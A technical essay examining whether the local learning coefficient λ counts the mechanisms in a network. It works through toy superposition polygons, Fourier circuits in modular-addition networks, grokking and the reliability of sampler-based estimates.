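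The solution written 5+ has the same pentagon as the 5-gon, and its sixth arrow has length zero. But its sixth bias is +1/12, so its sixth output is 1/12 for every input, whether or not the sixth feature is active. This is the feature's average value, since it is active one time in six and averages 1/2 when active.

The table gives the exact values of λ, with the squared error split according to which feature is active.

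| Solution | Error when one of the first five is active | Error when the sixth is active | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.0158 | 0.3333 | 0.06874 | 7 |
| 5+ | 0.0228 | 0.2569 | 0.06180 | 8.5 |
| 6-gon | 0.0482 | 0.0482 | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

The 6-gon reconstructs each of the first five features about three times worse than the 5-gon does. Its loss is still lower because it also represents the sixth feature, which the 5-gon misses completely.

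The values of λ come from counting directions in parameter space. The network has 18 parameters (12 weights and 6 biases). Rotating all the arrows together changes no dot product, so the loss is constant in one direction. Around the 6-gon, the loss rises quadratically in the other 17 directions, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5.

The 5-gon leaves three more parameters free, namely the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and the sixth bias. If that bias is below −0.29 and the arrow is shorter than 0.24, the sixth output stays at zero. The other five outputs don't change either, because their biases of −0.28 cancel anything the short arrow contributes. Chen and colleagues call a solution like this minimally singular, meaning that in suitable coordinates the loss near it is a sum of squares of some coordinates and doesn't depend on the rest. λ is then half the number of squares. Here 14 directions are constrained,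 so λ = 7.

If the data contain more features, larger polygons continue the series. The 7-gon has λ = 10 and the 8-gon has λ = 11.5, so each additional corner adds 1.5. Features the network ignores don't change λ. The 5-gon still has λ = 7 when eight features raise the number of parameters from 18 to 24. Among these polygons, λ therefore passes the count test, since it increases with the number of features represented and not with the size of the network. The effective-dimension reading predicts the same result, because each represented feature fixes three parameters.

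λ keeps rising even when another feature makes the network worse. With eight features, the paper's formulas give the 7-gon a loss of 0.1145 and the 8-gon a loss of 0.1155. The eighth arrow causes more interference than it saves in missed features, but it still adds 1.5 to λ.

### The tie between 5+ and the 6-gon

The 5+ solution represents five features and the 6-gon represents six, but both have a λ of 8.5 and a multiplicity of 1.

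The loss fixes the same three parameters in the 6-gon and 5+, the sixth arrow's two coordinates and its bias, but at different values. In the 6-gon, the sixth arrow has length 1.32 and points 60° away from its neighbors, and its bias is −0.62. In 5+, the bias must be exactly 1/12, the best constant guess. Because that bias is positive, the sixth output is always switched on, and a sixth arrow of any nonzero length would make that output respond to the other five features. A short arrow would also help the output respond to its own feature, but the harm is about twice the benefit, so the loss keeps both of the arrow's coordinates at zero.

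λ registers that these parameters are fixed and how sharply the loss rises around them, but not where they are fixed. An arrow that the loss holds at zero adds as much to λ as an arrow that carries a feature. So a rise of 1.5 from the 5-gon could mean that the network has found a place for the sixth feature, or only that it has learned the feature's average. This is what the effective-dimension reading predicts, and it is a clear failure for λ as a count of mechanisms.

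The 6-gon's loss is 0.0136 lower than that of 5+, so loss and λ together distinguish all three solutions in the table, while λ alone distinguishes only the 5-gon. Loss and λ also determine, to leading order, which solution a Bayesian learner prefers. The learner prefers the 6-gon to 5+ except at small sample sizes, and can prefer the 5-gon to both when data are scarce.

Even together, the loss and λ carry little information about how the features are arranged. There are six versions of the 5-gon, each ignoring a different feature, and all six have the same loss and the same λ. The six features can also go around the hexagon in 60 different orders, not counting rotations and reflections. The order determines which features interfere with each other, but it affects neither the loss nor λ. This is a fairly weak test because, within each group, the arrangements differ only in how the features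 are labeled, and a reasonable measure of structure might also give them the same score. The tie between 5+ and the 6-gon is more serious because no relabeling turns one into the other.

### What a Bayesian learner does as the data grow

Chen and colleagues tested whether the loss and λ predict which polygon a Bayesian learner will give the highest probability. They compared free energies, which combine the loss, λ and a constant that they approximated from the prior (the learner's belief before seeing data). Their prior gave small weights higher probability, which lowers the 6-gon's probability because its arrows are longer. The formula predicts that the 5-gon is more probable than the 6-gon up to 601 examples and less probable after that.

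They then sampled from the learner's actual distribution over weights, drawing 3,000 weight settings for each of ten datasets at every sample size. They classified each setting by the number of corners in the outline of its arrows and the number of positive biases. The 6-gon overtook the 5-gon between 600 and 700 examples. The 5+ solution appeared only rarely, which also fits the formula's prediction that it would overtake the 5-gon only at about 1,600 examples, long after the 6-gon had passed both.

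The predicted crossover point matches the observed one impressively well, but this is partly luck. The prediction includes a constant from the prior but omits other terms of similar size, and without that constant it would be near 445 examples. The paper's stated likelihood also halves the squared error, while the free-energy calculation doesn't. Including the factor of one half would move the prediction to about 1,300, so the match holds only if the sampler left it out too. It is safer to predict only that the learner moves from the solution with lower λ to the one with lower loss as the data grow. With only five features in the data, the sampled distribution moved from the 4-gon to the 5-gon in the same way.

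The method worked only for a middle range of dataset sizes. Below about 400 examples, the samples spread out and became hard to classify, and at 4,000 examples the sampler tended to get stuck in whichever solution it reached first.

### What happens during training

Chen and colleagues also trained networks on 1,000 examples with stochastic gradient descent, starting near high-loss variants of the 4-gon so that they could observe several transitions. About a quarter of the 30 random seeds produced a transition. In a second experiment, they started 400 runs from weight settings sampled from the Bayesian learner at 100 examples. In both experiments, the loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly, and the levels matched the losses of known polygons.

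In the names of the variants, each plus sign stands for an ignored feature whose output is fixed at its average, as in 5+. Each minus sign stands for a corner of the polygon whose output is always zero because its bias is strongly negative. So 4+−− represents two features and outputs the average for one and zero for the other three. The table lists the eight transitions observed in training. The losses are exact to three decimals, and the values of λ are estimates made at the polygons themselves.

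| Transition | Features represented | Loss | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4++−−− → 4+−− | 1 → 2 | 0.264 → 0.215 | 1.90 → 2.10 |
| 4+−− → 4− | 2 → 3 | 0.215 → 0.167 | 2.10 → 2.99 |
| 4+−−− → 4−− | 1 → 2 | 0.271 → 0.222 | 1.62 → 1.69 |
| 4++−− → 4+− | 2 → 3 | 0.208 → 0.160 | 2.60 → 3.39 |
| 4+− → 4 | 3 → 4 | 0.160 → 0.111 | 3.39 → 5.30 |
| 4++− → 4+ | 3 → 4 | 0.153 → 0.104 | 4.10 → 5.76 |
| 4+ → 5 | 4 → 5 | 0.104 → 0.069 | 5.76 → 7.71 |
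| 5 → 5+ | 5 → 5 | 0.069 → 0.062 | 7.71 → 9.91 |

In all eight transitions, the loss falls and the estimated λ rises. Chen and colleagues conjecture that each transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart, meaning a sample size at which the posterior switches from favoring one of the same two solutions to favoring the other. They calculated whether the two solutions' free energies cross, and found support for a crossing in six of the eight transitions. The result was inconclusive for 4++−−− → 4+−− and 4+−−− → 4−−, where any crossing would occur at a very small sample size. In those two, the estimated λ rose by only 0.20 and 0.07, far less than the variation between repeated estimates.

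The six out of eight result gives the conjecture less support than it seems to, because the check adds little to the observation that the estimates of λ rose. Every transition in the table lowers the loss, and when the loss falls and λ rises, the free energies cross (ignoring the constants). The check also compares only two solutions, and their order can reverse while a third is more probable than both. The conjecture doesn't claim that every Bayesian transition occurs in training, and the clearest one, from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, never did.

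The estimates may exaggerate the rise. Along the training runs, which used fixed sampler settings, the sampler sometimes drifted from a high-loss solution to a lower-loss one, which made some estimates negative. For the values in the table, Chen and colleagues used smaller steps around the high-loss solutions, in some cases fifty times smaller than around the 5-gon, but always took 10,000 steps. A sampler that takes the same number of smaller steps explores less, which can also lower the estimate. Only three of the eight transitions, the two inconclusive ones and 5 → 5+, compare estimates made with the same step size.

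The arrangement of the network explains the sequence better than λ does. In each of the first seven transitions, the network represents one more feature and guesses the average for one fewer, while the number of outputs stuck at zero stays the same. This is probably because small changes to the weights of an output that is zero for every input don't affect the loss, so gradient descent can't improve it. Small changes to the weights of an output stuck at a positive constant do affect the loss, so that output can still learn.

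The last transition, 5 → 5+, is the exception, because an output that was stuck at zero becomes a constant guess. The exact λ rises by 1.5, as it would if the network had gained a sixth feature. Someone who watched only λ would have no reason to think this transition differed from the one before. The estimates could even mislead them, since they are 9.91 for 5+ and 9.03 for the 6-gon, although the exact values are equal. At 5+, the loss rises in every direction except rotation, so gradient descent tends to stay there instead of going on to the 6-gon.

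Neubauer and Assis later reproduced the experiments and extended them to data in which several features are often active at once. They trained networks from hundreds of random seeds at each of several sparsity levels. Lower loss generally went with a higher estimated λ, though they warn that the absolute estimates depend heavily on the sampler's settings. Networks that started from random 4-gons rarely became hexagons, and their higher final losses seemed to be mainly due to outputs stuck at zero. At one intermediate sparsity, the runs with the lowest and highest estimates were both 4-gons, so the number of corners didn't determine λ there.

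### The 4-gons, where the simple count fails

The 4-gon's neighboring arrows are exactly 90° apart and its biases are exactly zero, so its outputs are at the point where a ReLU switches on. The slope of the loss is zero there, but its curvature depends on the direction of movement. The 4-gon and most of its variants are therefore not minimally singular, and a single table of second derivatives can't give λ. For a network with only four features, Chen and colleagues divided the area around the 4-gon into regions and found that λ was 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5, depending on the region. For networks with more than four features, they had no exact value for the 4-gons and relied on estimates. In the simplest variant, all four outputs are shut off, the loss of the four-feature network is locally constant, and λ is 0.

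The volume law still gives a single value of λ for the standard 4-gon. With four features, the model has 12 parameters, and rotating all the arrows together leaves the loss unchanged. The four angles between neighboring arrows add up to 360°, so none can widen unless another narrows below 90° and causes interference. A small change to any of these angles, or to any length or bias, therefore raises the loss in proportion to the square of the change. This constrains all 11 remaining directions, so λ = 11/2 = 5.5. The lower regional values come from treating some angles as free, but those angles can't move far without leaving the region.

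With six features, the 4-gon also has two unused arrows. Its four working outputs have zero biases and can't cancel any interference, so the loss keeps both unused arrows at zero. This adds four constrained directions, for a total of 15, so λ = 7.5. The 5-gon represents one more feature, but its negative biases leave its unused arrow free to vary, so its λ is only 7. The exact coefficient therefore falls by 0.5 from the 4-gon to the 5-gon, while the published estimates rise from 5.3 to 7.7. Either the sampler's short steps or its coarse tolerance could explain the low estimate at the 4-gon. Seven of the eight training transitions start from a 4-gon or one of its variants, so most of the comparison with Bayesian learning depends on estimates of this kind.

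## Modular addition: networks with different numbers of circuits

A network trained on modular addition usually contains several circuits that all do the same job, unlike the toy model of superposition, where each represented feature does a different job. We can count these circuits, so we can check directly whether λ rises with their number.

In modular addition, the network receives two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and must output the remainder after dividing a + b by p, where p is usually prime. With p = 53, the answer for 30 and 40 is 17. There are only p² possible input pairs (2,809 for p = 53), so researchers train a network on some of them and test it on the rest.

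Modular addition is the standard example of grokking, which Power and colleagues reported in 2022. A network answers all its training examples correctly but does little better than chance on test examples until much later in training, when its test accuracy jumps. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose that the network learns a memorizing solution quickly and a generalizing one slowly, but that the generalizing one is more efficient, meaning it produces larger output scores from weights of the same overall size. They also suggest that memorizing becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while generalizing does not.

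### How the circuits add

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 how a small trained network does the addition. Each of its circuits uses one frequency, a whole number k. The circuit represents the inputs a and b as points on a circle, at the angles 2πka/p and 2πkb/p, by storing the cosine and sine of each angle. It then combines the two points using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its counterpart for sines, which gives the point at the angle 2πk(a + b)/p. Subtracting p from a + b changes this angle by k full turns, so the sum and its remainder after division by p give the same point. The circuit gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.

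A single circuit separates the right answer from the closest wrong one by only a narrow margin. For p = 53, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.993. Networks widen this margin by adding the scores from circuits with different frequencies, because a wrong answer that scores almost as high as the right one at one frequency usually scores poorly at another. The model card *Grokking on modular addition* describes a network trained at p = 53 that uses the frequencies 2, 9, 20 and 25 at similar strengths. If the strengths were exactly equal, the right answer would score 4 and the closest wrong answer 2.23, a margin of 1.77 compared with 0.007 for one circuit.

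We can count the circuits by applying a Fourier transform to the network's weights and looking for frequencies that stand out. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) found that each neuron responds mainly to the sine and cosine of a single frequency, in networks that grokked and in networks that learned steadily. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, makes counting easier. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), it prunes the frequencies that the network doesn't need. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that the usefulness of Fourier circuits doesn't explain why training finds them, but to test λ we only need to know that they exist.

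### Networks that learned the rule

Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob estimated λ for such networks at a hackathon in October 2023. Their networks had a learned representation of each number and a single layer. They report sizes of about 500 to 8,000 "neurons" but probably mean weights, since they also describe a two-weight model by Lau and colleagues as having two neurons. They trained networks of three sizes on addition modulo primes up to 53, apparently starting at 23, and averaged five runs for each prime. The networks answered nearly all questions correctly, including those they had not seen in training.

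At each network size, the estimate grew almost exactly in proportion to p, with a slope of about 8. The largest network had more than three times as many parameters as the smallest, but its estimates were only slightly higher, as one would hope for a measure that ignores unused weights. However, λ depends on width in the quadratic networks for which Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) later derived exact formulas.

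The theoretical value for one circuit was 4p, half of what they measured. They left the derivation for another post, but the figure is plausible because a circuit needs two coordinates on a circle for each of the p inputs and two more numbers to score each of the p outputs, which makes 4p in total. They suggested that the estimate was twice as high because a network might need at least two circuits to reach the low losses they observed.

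The gap could be a factor of four instead of two. Panickssery and Vaintrob write the volume law with the exponent d/2 and call d the learning coefficient, so their predicted 4p is an effective dimension, or 2λ. The estimator of Lau and colleagues returns λ. If Panickssery and Vaintrob plotted its output without doubling it, they should have compared it with 2p. This wouldn't affect the straight line or the comparisons between networks, but the agreement with theory would be weaker.

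These networks also have no exact λ, because their cross-entropy loss has no minimum at any finite setting of the weights. Once a network gets every training answer right, scaling up its output weights always makes it more confident and lowers the loss further. The estimates describe how the loss responds to disturbances of a certain size in the weights of a nearly optimal network.

### Networks that memorized a table

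For comparison, Panickssery and Vaintrob trained networks of the same design on random tables. Each pair of numbers got a random answer, with the same answer for (a, b) and (b, a). No rule predicts the entries, so the network has to store them. The tables ranged from p = 5 to p = 40 in steps of 5, but they mainly trusted the results up to p = 25. The number of weights grows in proportion to p, while the number of entries grows with its square, so the networks were too small to store the larger tables.

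Up to p = 25, the estimate was almost exactly 0.8p² plus a constant. Since 80 percent of the entries were in the training set, each memorized entry added about 1 to the estimate. This fits the idea that a memorized item has an effective dimension of roughly one, which Vaintrob describes as folklore in *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a published conversation with Kaarel.

The match is a little odd, though, because the table is symmetric. At p = 25, the training set has 500 entries, but only about 310 are different facts, and the rest repeat a fact with a and b swapped. An estimate near 500 suggests that the networks stored both versions, or that the agreement is partly a coincidence.

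At p = 25, ignoring the constant, the two formulas give 500 for the random table and 200 for addition. The random-table network, whose answers have no organization, therefore has a higher λ than the addition network, which uses interlocking trigonometric steps. We should expect this order if λ measures effective dimension, and the reverse if it measures organization.

The difference in growth rates separates memorizing from generalizing, but a single value of λ doesn't. If both formulas held for smaller tables, they would give the same λ at p = 10, and the memorizing network would have the lower λ below that. The comparison also changes both the data and the solution. A better test would compare two networks that both fit the addition table, one by memorizing it and one by rule.

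Panickssery and Vaintrob also estimated λ during training, before the networks reached a minimum. They adjusted the temperature and kept the sampler from moving directly along the slope of the loss, since it would otherwise move to better solutions. The estimates used only training data but tracked the networks' performance on unseen questions. One reader replied that the λ curve didn't show where generalization began, and that falling training loss could explain the curve's rise.

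Researchers later repeated the measurement on a grokking network and found that λ closely followed the test loss. But the overall size of the weights followed nearly the same curve, so in that network λ added little information beyond this much simpler measurement.

The original networks mostly didn't grok in the usual sense of memorizing the training data first and generalizing later. Vaintrob uses "grokking" for any sudden improvement on unseen data. In the conversation with Kaarel, he says that in most of the designs they tried, test performance rose sharply long before training accuracy passed 50 percent. The training curves are therefore weak evidence about networks that memorize everything first. They also can't show whether λ rises by a step for each new circuit, because the circuits for modular addition form at about the same time, as Vaintrob writes in *the memorization generalization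 spectrum and learning*.

### Four circuits or seven

In the finished networks at p = 53, λ fails the count test. Different runs had learned between four and seven circuits, but their estimates of λ were all within about 10 percent of each other. If every circuit contributed the same amount to λ, a network with seven circuits would have a λ 75 percent higher than a network with four.

Panickssery and Vaintrob explain this with the minimum rule. In their idealized picture, any one circuit can solve the task alone, so a network with several circuits of equal size has the same λ as a network with one.

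They also give a more general loss for a task that needs at least k of the c circuits present. This loss multiplies the squared errors within each group of c − k + 1 circuits and adds up the products over all such groups. For k = 1, the only group contains every circuit, so the loss is the simple product. For k = c, each circuit is its own group, so the loss is the sum of the squared errors.

The coefficient of this loss is easy to work out if the circuits use separate weights and have the same λ individually, which we can call λ₁. For the loss to be below ε, the product in every group must be below ε. The largest share of the volume comes from settings where all the circuits are about equally accurate, each with a squared error of ε^(1/(c−k+1)). For each circuit, the share of settings this accurate is ε^(λ₁/(c−k+1)). Multiplying the shares for all c circuits gives

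λ = λ₁ × c/(c − k + 1)

The table gives λ as a multiple of λ₁, next to the measured values. The measured multiple is the measured value divided by 4p, the value used for one circuit.

| Circuits the task needs | Four present | Seven present |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1 |
| Two | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| Three | 2 | 1.4 |
| All of them | 4 | 7 |
| Measured | about 2 | about 2 |

No row fits both measurements. If the task needs two circuits, λ would be nearly the same for networks with four and seven, but it wouldn't be double the single-circuit value, as the researchers suggested it might be. If the task needs three, λ would be double that value with four circuits, but 30 percent lower with seven than with four. The first two rows remain possible if the factor of two comes from the sampler or the units. The last row is far from the data either way.

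Panickssery and Vaintrob doubted the idealized picture themselves, noting that a network with several circuits tends to have a much lower loss than the product would suggest. The margins for the frequencies 2, 9, 20 and 25 show why. Making one circuit four times stronger raises its margin only from 0.007 to 0.028, but four different circuits together reach 1.77. The circuits are not simply redundant, because each can produce the right answer alone but only several together can produce it with a large margin.

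In a later post, *efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons*, Vaintrob explains the result with an account in which the circuits' contributions add. He treats λ as the ratio of a circuit's complexity to the amount it reduces the error, measured on a logarithmic scale. A generalizing circuit has a complexity of about p and helps with every question, so its ratio grows like p. A memorized entry has a complexity of about 1 but helps with only one question in p², so its ratio grows like p². Seven generalizing circuits have seven times the complexity and seven times the effect of one, so the ratio is the same.

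This picture fits both growth rates and the flat result for different numbers of circuits. If it is right, λ measures how much complexity each improvement requires, not how much mechanism the network contains. But Vaintrob calls the picture a cartoon and ignores constant factors, so it can't explain the factor of two. He supports it with the 2023 experiments, which makes it an interpretation of old data rather than a new test.

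The flat result also doesn't fit a simple count of curved directions. Panickssery and Vaintrob expected the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, to give an effective dimension that was either zero or rose with the number of circuits. The estimated λ was above zero but didn't rise as circuits were added. This is still compatible with the effective-dimension reading if additional circuits loosen the constraints on the existing ones.

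### How strong the evidence is

The result comes from a weekend project that wasn't peer reviewed, although the code is public. The averages are over five runs per prime, and the write-up gives only the range of circuit counts and the approximate spread of the estimates. The data wouldn't show a 2 or 3 percent rise in λ with each additional circuit.

The comparison also used the prime at which training worked least well. Panickssery and Vaintrob say that their estimates were cleaner when the loss was very close to zero, and that their short training runs left a higher loss for primes above 50. The sampler may also have biased the estimates. In the linear networks that Hitchcock and Hoogland studied, plain SGLD gave estimates that were too low at the most degenerate settings. If networks with more spare circuits are more degenerate, the same bias could hide some of a rise in λ. But for the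 simple count to be right, the bias would have to hide nearly all of a 75 percent rise, which seems unlikely.

The study counted circuits by frequency and did not compare λ between types of circuit, so it doesn't test whether λ distinguishes kinds of mechanism. Earlier researchers had described two types, the "clock" and the "pizza", but *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* argues that both kinds of network implement the same algorithm.

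Panickssery and Vaintrob expected λ to be independent of the number of circuits only for a middle range of regularization, which keeps weights small. They predicted that λ would rise in proportion to the number of circuits under strong regularization, where each circuit is small, and that the estimate would break down under weak regularization, where the circuits are large. A likely reason for the breakdown is that the margins become so wide that the sampler's perturbations hardly change the loss. Nobody seems to have tested these predictions since.

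Vaintrob later proposed another way to detect the number of circuits. In *Memorization-generalization in practice*, he predicts that as the sampling temperature gradually rises, the estimate of λ will stay level and then change each time the noise disables a group of equally efficient circuits. A longer level stretch would mean that the group contains more circuits, or bigger ones, so even this measurement couldn't separate the number of circuits from their size.

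Changing the temperature only rescales the loss, so it leaves the exact λ unchanged, as one reader objected. But an estimate of λ made at a finite temperature can change, as it can for polynomials whose higher terms barely affect the error. *Interpreting Complexity* reports that different temperatures reveal qualitatively different internal structure. Its experiments include a two-layer transformer trained on both modular addition and modular multiplication.

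Lakkapragada ran a larger version of the original experiment, training 500 networks of the same design at p = 53 on 40 percent of the questions. Of these, 168 grokked, and he estimated λ before and after the jump in each. He tested whether the change in free energy predicts how long grokking takes and found only a weak relationship. He did not count the circuits. All 500 runs took a little over a week on ordinary processors, so it would not take much computation to repeat them with several strengths of weight decay and count the frequencies in each network.

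## Modular addition in quadratic networks: width, memorization and generalization

The networks in the 2023 study had no exact λ because their loss has no minimum at any finite weights. In *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing a network and a loss for which a perfect solution exists, and derived formulas for λ. They argue that grokking moves a network from a memorizing solution with a higher λ to a generalizing one with a lower λ.

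### From weights to atoms

The network has one hidden layer of K neurons. Its input has 2p entries, all zero except for a 1 marking a in the first half and a 1 marking b in the second half. Each neuron adds its weight for a to its weight for b and squares the sum. The square contains the product of the two weights, which is needed for terms like cos x cos y in the identity behind Fourier circuits. Each neuron has another p weights that connect its squared value to the p possible answers.

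Let w be a neuron's 2p input weights and v its p output weights. The neuron adds v(w·x)² to the outputs. This depends on w only through the products of its entries, which form the matrix wwᵀ, so v and wwᵀ together determine what the neuron computes. We call this combination an atom. The network computes a sum of K atoms, and changing the weights affects the loss only if it changes that sum.

An atom has 3p weights but can change in only 3p − 1 independent ways, because doubling w and dividing v by four leaves v(w·x)² the same. Suppose that every neuron is active and that a change in one atom can't cancel a change in another. The sum can then move in K(3p − 1) independent directions. Near a perfect solution, the squared error grows with the square of the movement in each direction, so λ is half their number:

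λ = K(3p − 1)/2

For generic weights (weights with no special relations between them), the formula gives λ = 80,896 when p = 53 and K = 1,024. This is within 1 percent of 81,408, half the network's 162,816 weights, because the formula removes only one scaling freedom per neuron.

The formula depends on the size of the network and uses nothing specific to addition. By the same argument, a network of this size that fitted a random table perfectly with generic weights would also have a λ of 80,896. λ can therefore provide information about the mechanism only if learning it makes the weights non-generic.

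In such cases, Cullen and colleagues replace K with an effective width, the number of distinct active atoms. A neuron whose output weights are all zero doesn't count. If the matrices wwᵀ of several neurons are linearly dependent, only the independent ones count, so two neurons with the same input weights count as one. For p = 53, each atom that counts adds 79 to λ.

This correction overcorrects for silent neurons. If a neuron's output weights are zero but its input weights are not, the input weights can change freely, but moving any of the 53 output weights away from zero changes the network's answers. Unless other neurons can compensate, those output weights must stay at zero to fit the data, so the silent neuron adds 53/2 = 26.5 to λ. The same happened with the unused arrow in the toy model's 5+ solution.

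### How much the data can constrain

The generic formula also assumes that any change to an atom changes the outputs, which is not true on the limited inputs of modular addition. If we add a constant to all of a neuron's weights for a and subtract it from all of its weights for b, the neuron responds to every pair as before. Cullen and colleagues account for this freedom in their appendix on memorization but not in the generic formula. Including it there would give K(3p − 2)/2, or 80,384.

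The number of outputs sets a much lower limit on λ. The 2,809 pairs have 53 outputs each, or 148,877 in total, so the 161,792 directions can't all change the outputs independently. If λ is half the number of independent changes, as in the derivation, it can't exceed about 74,439. The networks trained on only 40 percent of the pairs, about 1,123, which have 59,519 outputs and so limit λ on the training data to about 29,760. By this count, λ stops rising with width at about 380 neurons.

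At that limit, a memorizing network and a generalizing one have the same λ if small changes to their weights can adjust every training output independently. λ would then depend only on the size of the training set. For λ to fall during grokking, the network would have to reach a generalizing solution where small weight changes can no longer adjust all the training outputs independently.

### Whether λ should fall during grokking

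For the memorizing solution, Cullen and colleagues assume that the input weights stay at their random starting values and only the output weights change, a "lazy" regime that other researchers have proposed as a description of early training. Only the pK output weights can then add to λ, so λ is at most pK/2, or 27,136 in the example. Random input weights reach this bound because the 1,024 neurons have independent patterns of response over the 2,809 input pairs.

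The generic late value, 80,896, is about three times as high. Taken at face value, the two formulas imply that λ rises during grokking, the opposite of what Cullen and colleagues claim.

This is because the early calculation holds 108,544 input weights fixed, so its value is in effect a refined LLC for the output layer, while the late value is for the whole network. If the memorizing network's input weights can also vary, the generic formula applies there too, since random input weights are generic. It gives the same 80,896, before accounting for the limits set by the data.

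The paper has another early-training formula that lets all the weights vary. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around its starting weights, so λ is half the number of independent ways the weights can change the outputs. With this formula, the memorizing network's λ starts near the highest value the count allows, so the generalizing network's λ can be equal or lower, but not much higher.

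If we keep the frozen-layer value for memorization, restoring the claimed order requires an effective width of 343 atoms or fewer, about a third of the neurons. Silencing neurons wouldn't be enough, because silent neurons with generic input weights still add to λ. With 300 active neurons and 724 such silent ones, λ on the full table would be 300 × 79 + 724 × 26.5 = 42,886. The output weights alone contribute 27,136 as long as the neurons' responses remain independent.

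Redundancy between active neurons could restore the order. Suppose each neuron specializes in one frequency, as in the previous section's networks. Its input weights are then a mixture of four waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the two numbers. Such mixtures give at most 10 linearly independent matrices wwᵀ. There are 26 possible frequencies for p = 53, so the network has at most 260 distinct atoms, however wide it is. The table compares the resulting values with the others.

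| Calculation for p = 53, K = 1,024 | λ |
|---|---|
| Half of all the weights | 81,408 |
| Generic formula | 80,896 |
| Limit from all 2,809 pairs | 74,439 |
| Limit from the training pairs | about 29,760 |
| Memorizing, input weights frozen | 27,136 |
| 343 distinct atoms | 27,097 |
| All 26 frequencies, 260 atoms | 20,540 |
| Seven frequencies, 70 atoms | 5,530 |

If the last two rows are roughly right, λ falls during grokking because many neurons come to share a few frequencies. A lower λ would then indicate organization, and λ would depend on the number of frequencies but not on width.

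However, the last two rows count only first-order constraints. Redundant neurons may also be subject to weaker constraints, like the one on the weight in the w⁴ example. The inequality that Graziani used for cusps allows λ to be as high as about 43,000 for the seven-frequency network. Cullen and colleagues' claim is plausible, but their formulas don't prove it.

### What the experiments measured

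Cullen and colleagues then estimated λ in trained networks. In the standard setup, they trained a network with p = 53 for 100,000 passes over the data, using a small weight decay. The sampler ran three chains of 600 draws each, with the same settings for every network.

The final estimate rose linearly with p at each width and with width at each p. Networks of every width generalized. Cullen and colleagues infer that a wide network isn't simply a narrow one with redundant neurons added, since its λ would then equal the narrow network's.

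The straight lines are weak support for the generic formula, because half the parameter count and the frozen-layer formula also predict them. All three are proportional to K and almost exactly proportional to p. Telling them apart requires the slopes of the lines, but the measured slopes depend on the sampler. In an appendix, Cullen and colleagues report that adjusting the sampler's localization strength and step size changed the estimate for a single network by orders of magnitude. They conclude that exact comparisons with theory are difficult.

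The estimate a perfect sampler would return for a quadratic bowl shows why. Each constrained direction contributes exactly 1/2 to λ, however gently the loss curves along it. With the settings used here (nβ = 30 and spring stiffness γ = 5), a direction in which the loss has second derivative h contributes 15h/(30h + 5) to the estimate. This is 0.43 when h = 1 but only 0.03 when h = 0.01. If the loss curves gently in every direction, the estimate is about three times the Hessian trace, and making the spring ten times stiffer lowers it about tenfold without changing the exact λ.

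The lines are also hard to reconcile with the limit from the training data. At that limit, λ would stay level as width increased and would grow with the cube of p. The standard network had 1,024 neurons, far more than the roughly 380 at which the limit takes effect. If the linear rise continues to 1,024 neurons, the estimates don't match the exact λ on the training pairs, at least for generic weights.

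Another gap in the argument about redundant neurons is its assumption that spare neurons add nothing to λ. Adding silent neurons to a narrow network could raise λ by up to 26.5 per neuron, about a third of what an active neuron adds, and λ would also rise linearly with width. But this line would not pass through zero, because the active neurons contribute a fixed amount. An estimate strictly proportional to width would count against silent neurons as the explanation for the rise.

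The training curves fit the claim about grokking better. In a network with p = 53 and 1,024 neurons, the estimate rose to a peak and then fell as the network began to generalize. As in the 2023 study, the estimate closely followed performance on unseen pairs even though it was calculated from only the training data. The pattern was similar across different widths, learning rates, amounts of weight decay and values of p.

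Higher learning rates went with lower peaks and less severe grokking. Cullen and colleagues measure severity as the gap between training and test accuracy, averaged over training. If a network fits its training data immediately but gets nearly every test question wrong until halfway through training, then gets them all right, its severity is about 0.5. They set severity to zero for networks that end below 95 percent test accuracy. They suggest that high learning rates steer training away from sharp, high-λ regions, but describe this as an interpretation, not a consequence of the theory. A high learning rate could also shorten the delay and lower the peak for separate reasons.

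The estimate can fall even when exact λ does not. Weight decay shrinks the weights, which can reduce the curvature of the loss, so that each direction contributes less to the estimate even if the number of constrained directions stays the same. This could explain why the estimate followed nearly the same curve as the overall size of the weights in the grokking network from the previous section.

The Hessian trace could provide a partial check on this explanation. Cullen and colleagues estimated the trace by multiplying the matrix of second derivatives by 100 random vectors, without constructing the whole matrix. They take a falling trace as a sign that training is moving toward flatter regions, which they also want to detect with λ. If the estimate of λ reflected only gentle curvature, it would stay proportional to the trace throughout training, so a change in their ratio when the network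 generalized would mean that the estimate is more than a rescaled trace.

Even then, this wouldn't show that the estimate detects Fourier circuits. The trace weights steep directions heavily, while each direction adds at most 1/2 to the estimate of λ, so the two can diverge when curvature shifts from some directions to others. The trace can also be misleading if the network isn't at a minimum, because upward and downward curvature cancel. For example, the surface x² − y² has a trace of zero at the origin but is not flat there.

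### What a lower coefficient would explain

Even if the generalizing solution has the lower λ, this wouldn't explain why grokking takes so long. When two solutions fit the data equally well, there is no trade-off between accuracy and complexity, so the free-energy formula favors the one with the lower λ at every large sample size. This gives a Bayesian learner no reason to memorize first. The delay must come from how the network trains, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis describes which solution a Bayesian learner prefers, not how gradient descent reaches it.

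Lakkapragada tried to connect the two using the Arrhenius law from chemistry, which gives the rate of a reaction. He proposed that the time a network takes to change solutions grows exponentially with the drop in free energy. The result for modular addition was weak. He also tested the proposal on the toy model of superposition, where the slope of the fitted line changed sign when he used a simpler method to detect transitions. The analogy itself is doubtful, because the Arrhenius rate depends on the height of the barrier between two states, not on the difference in energy between them.

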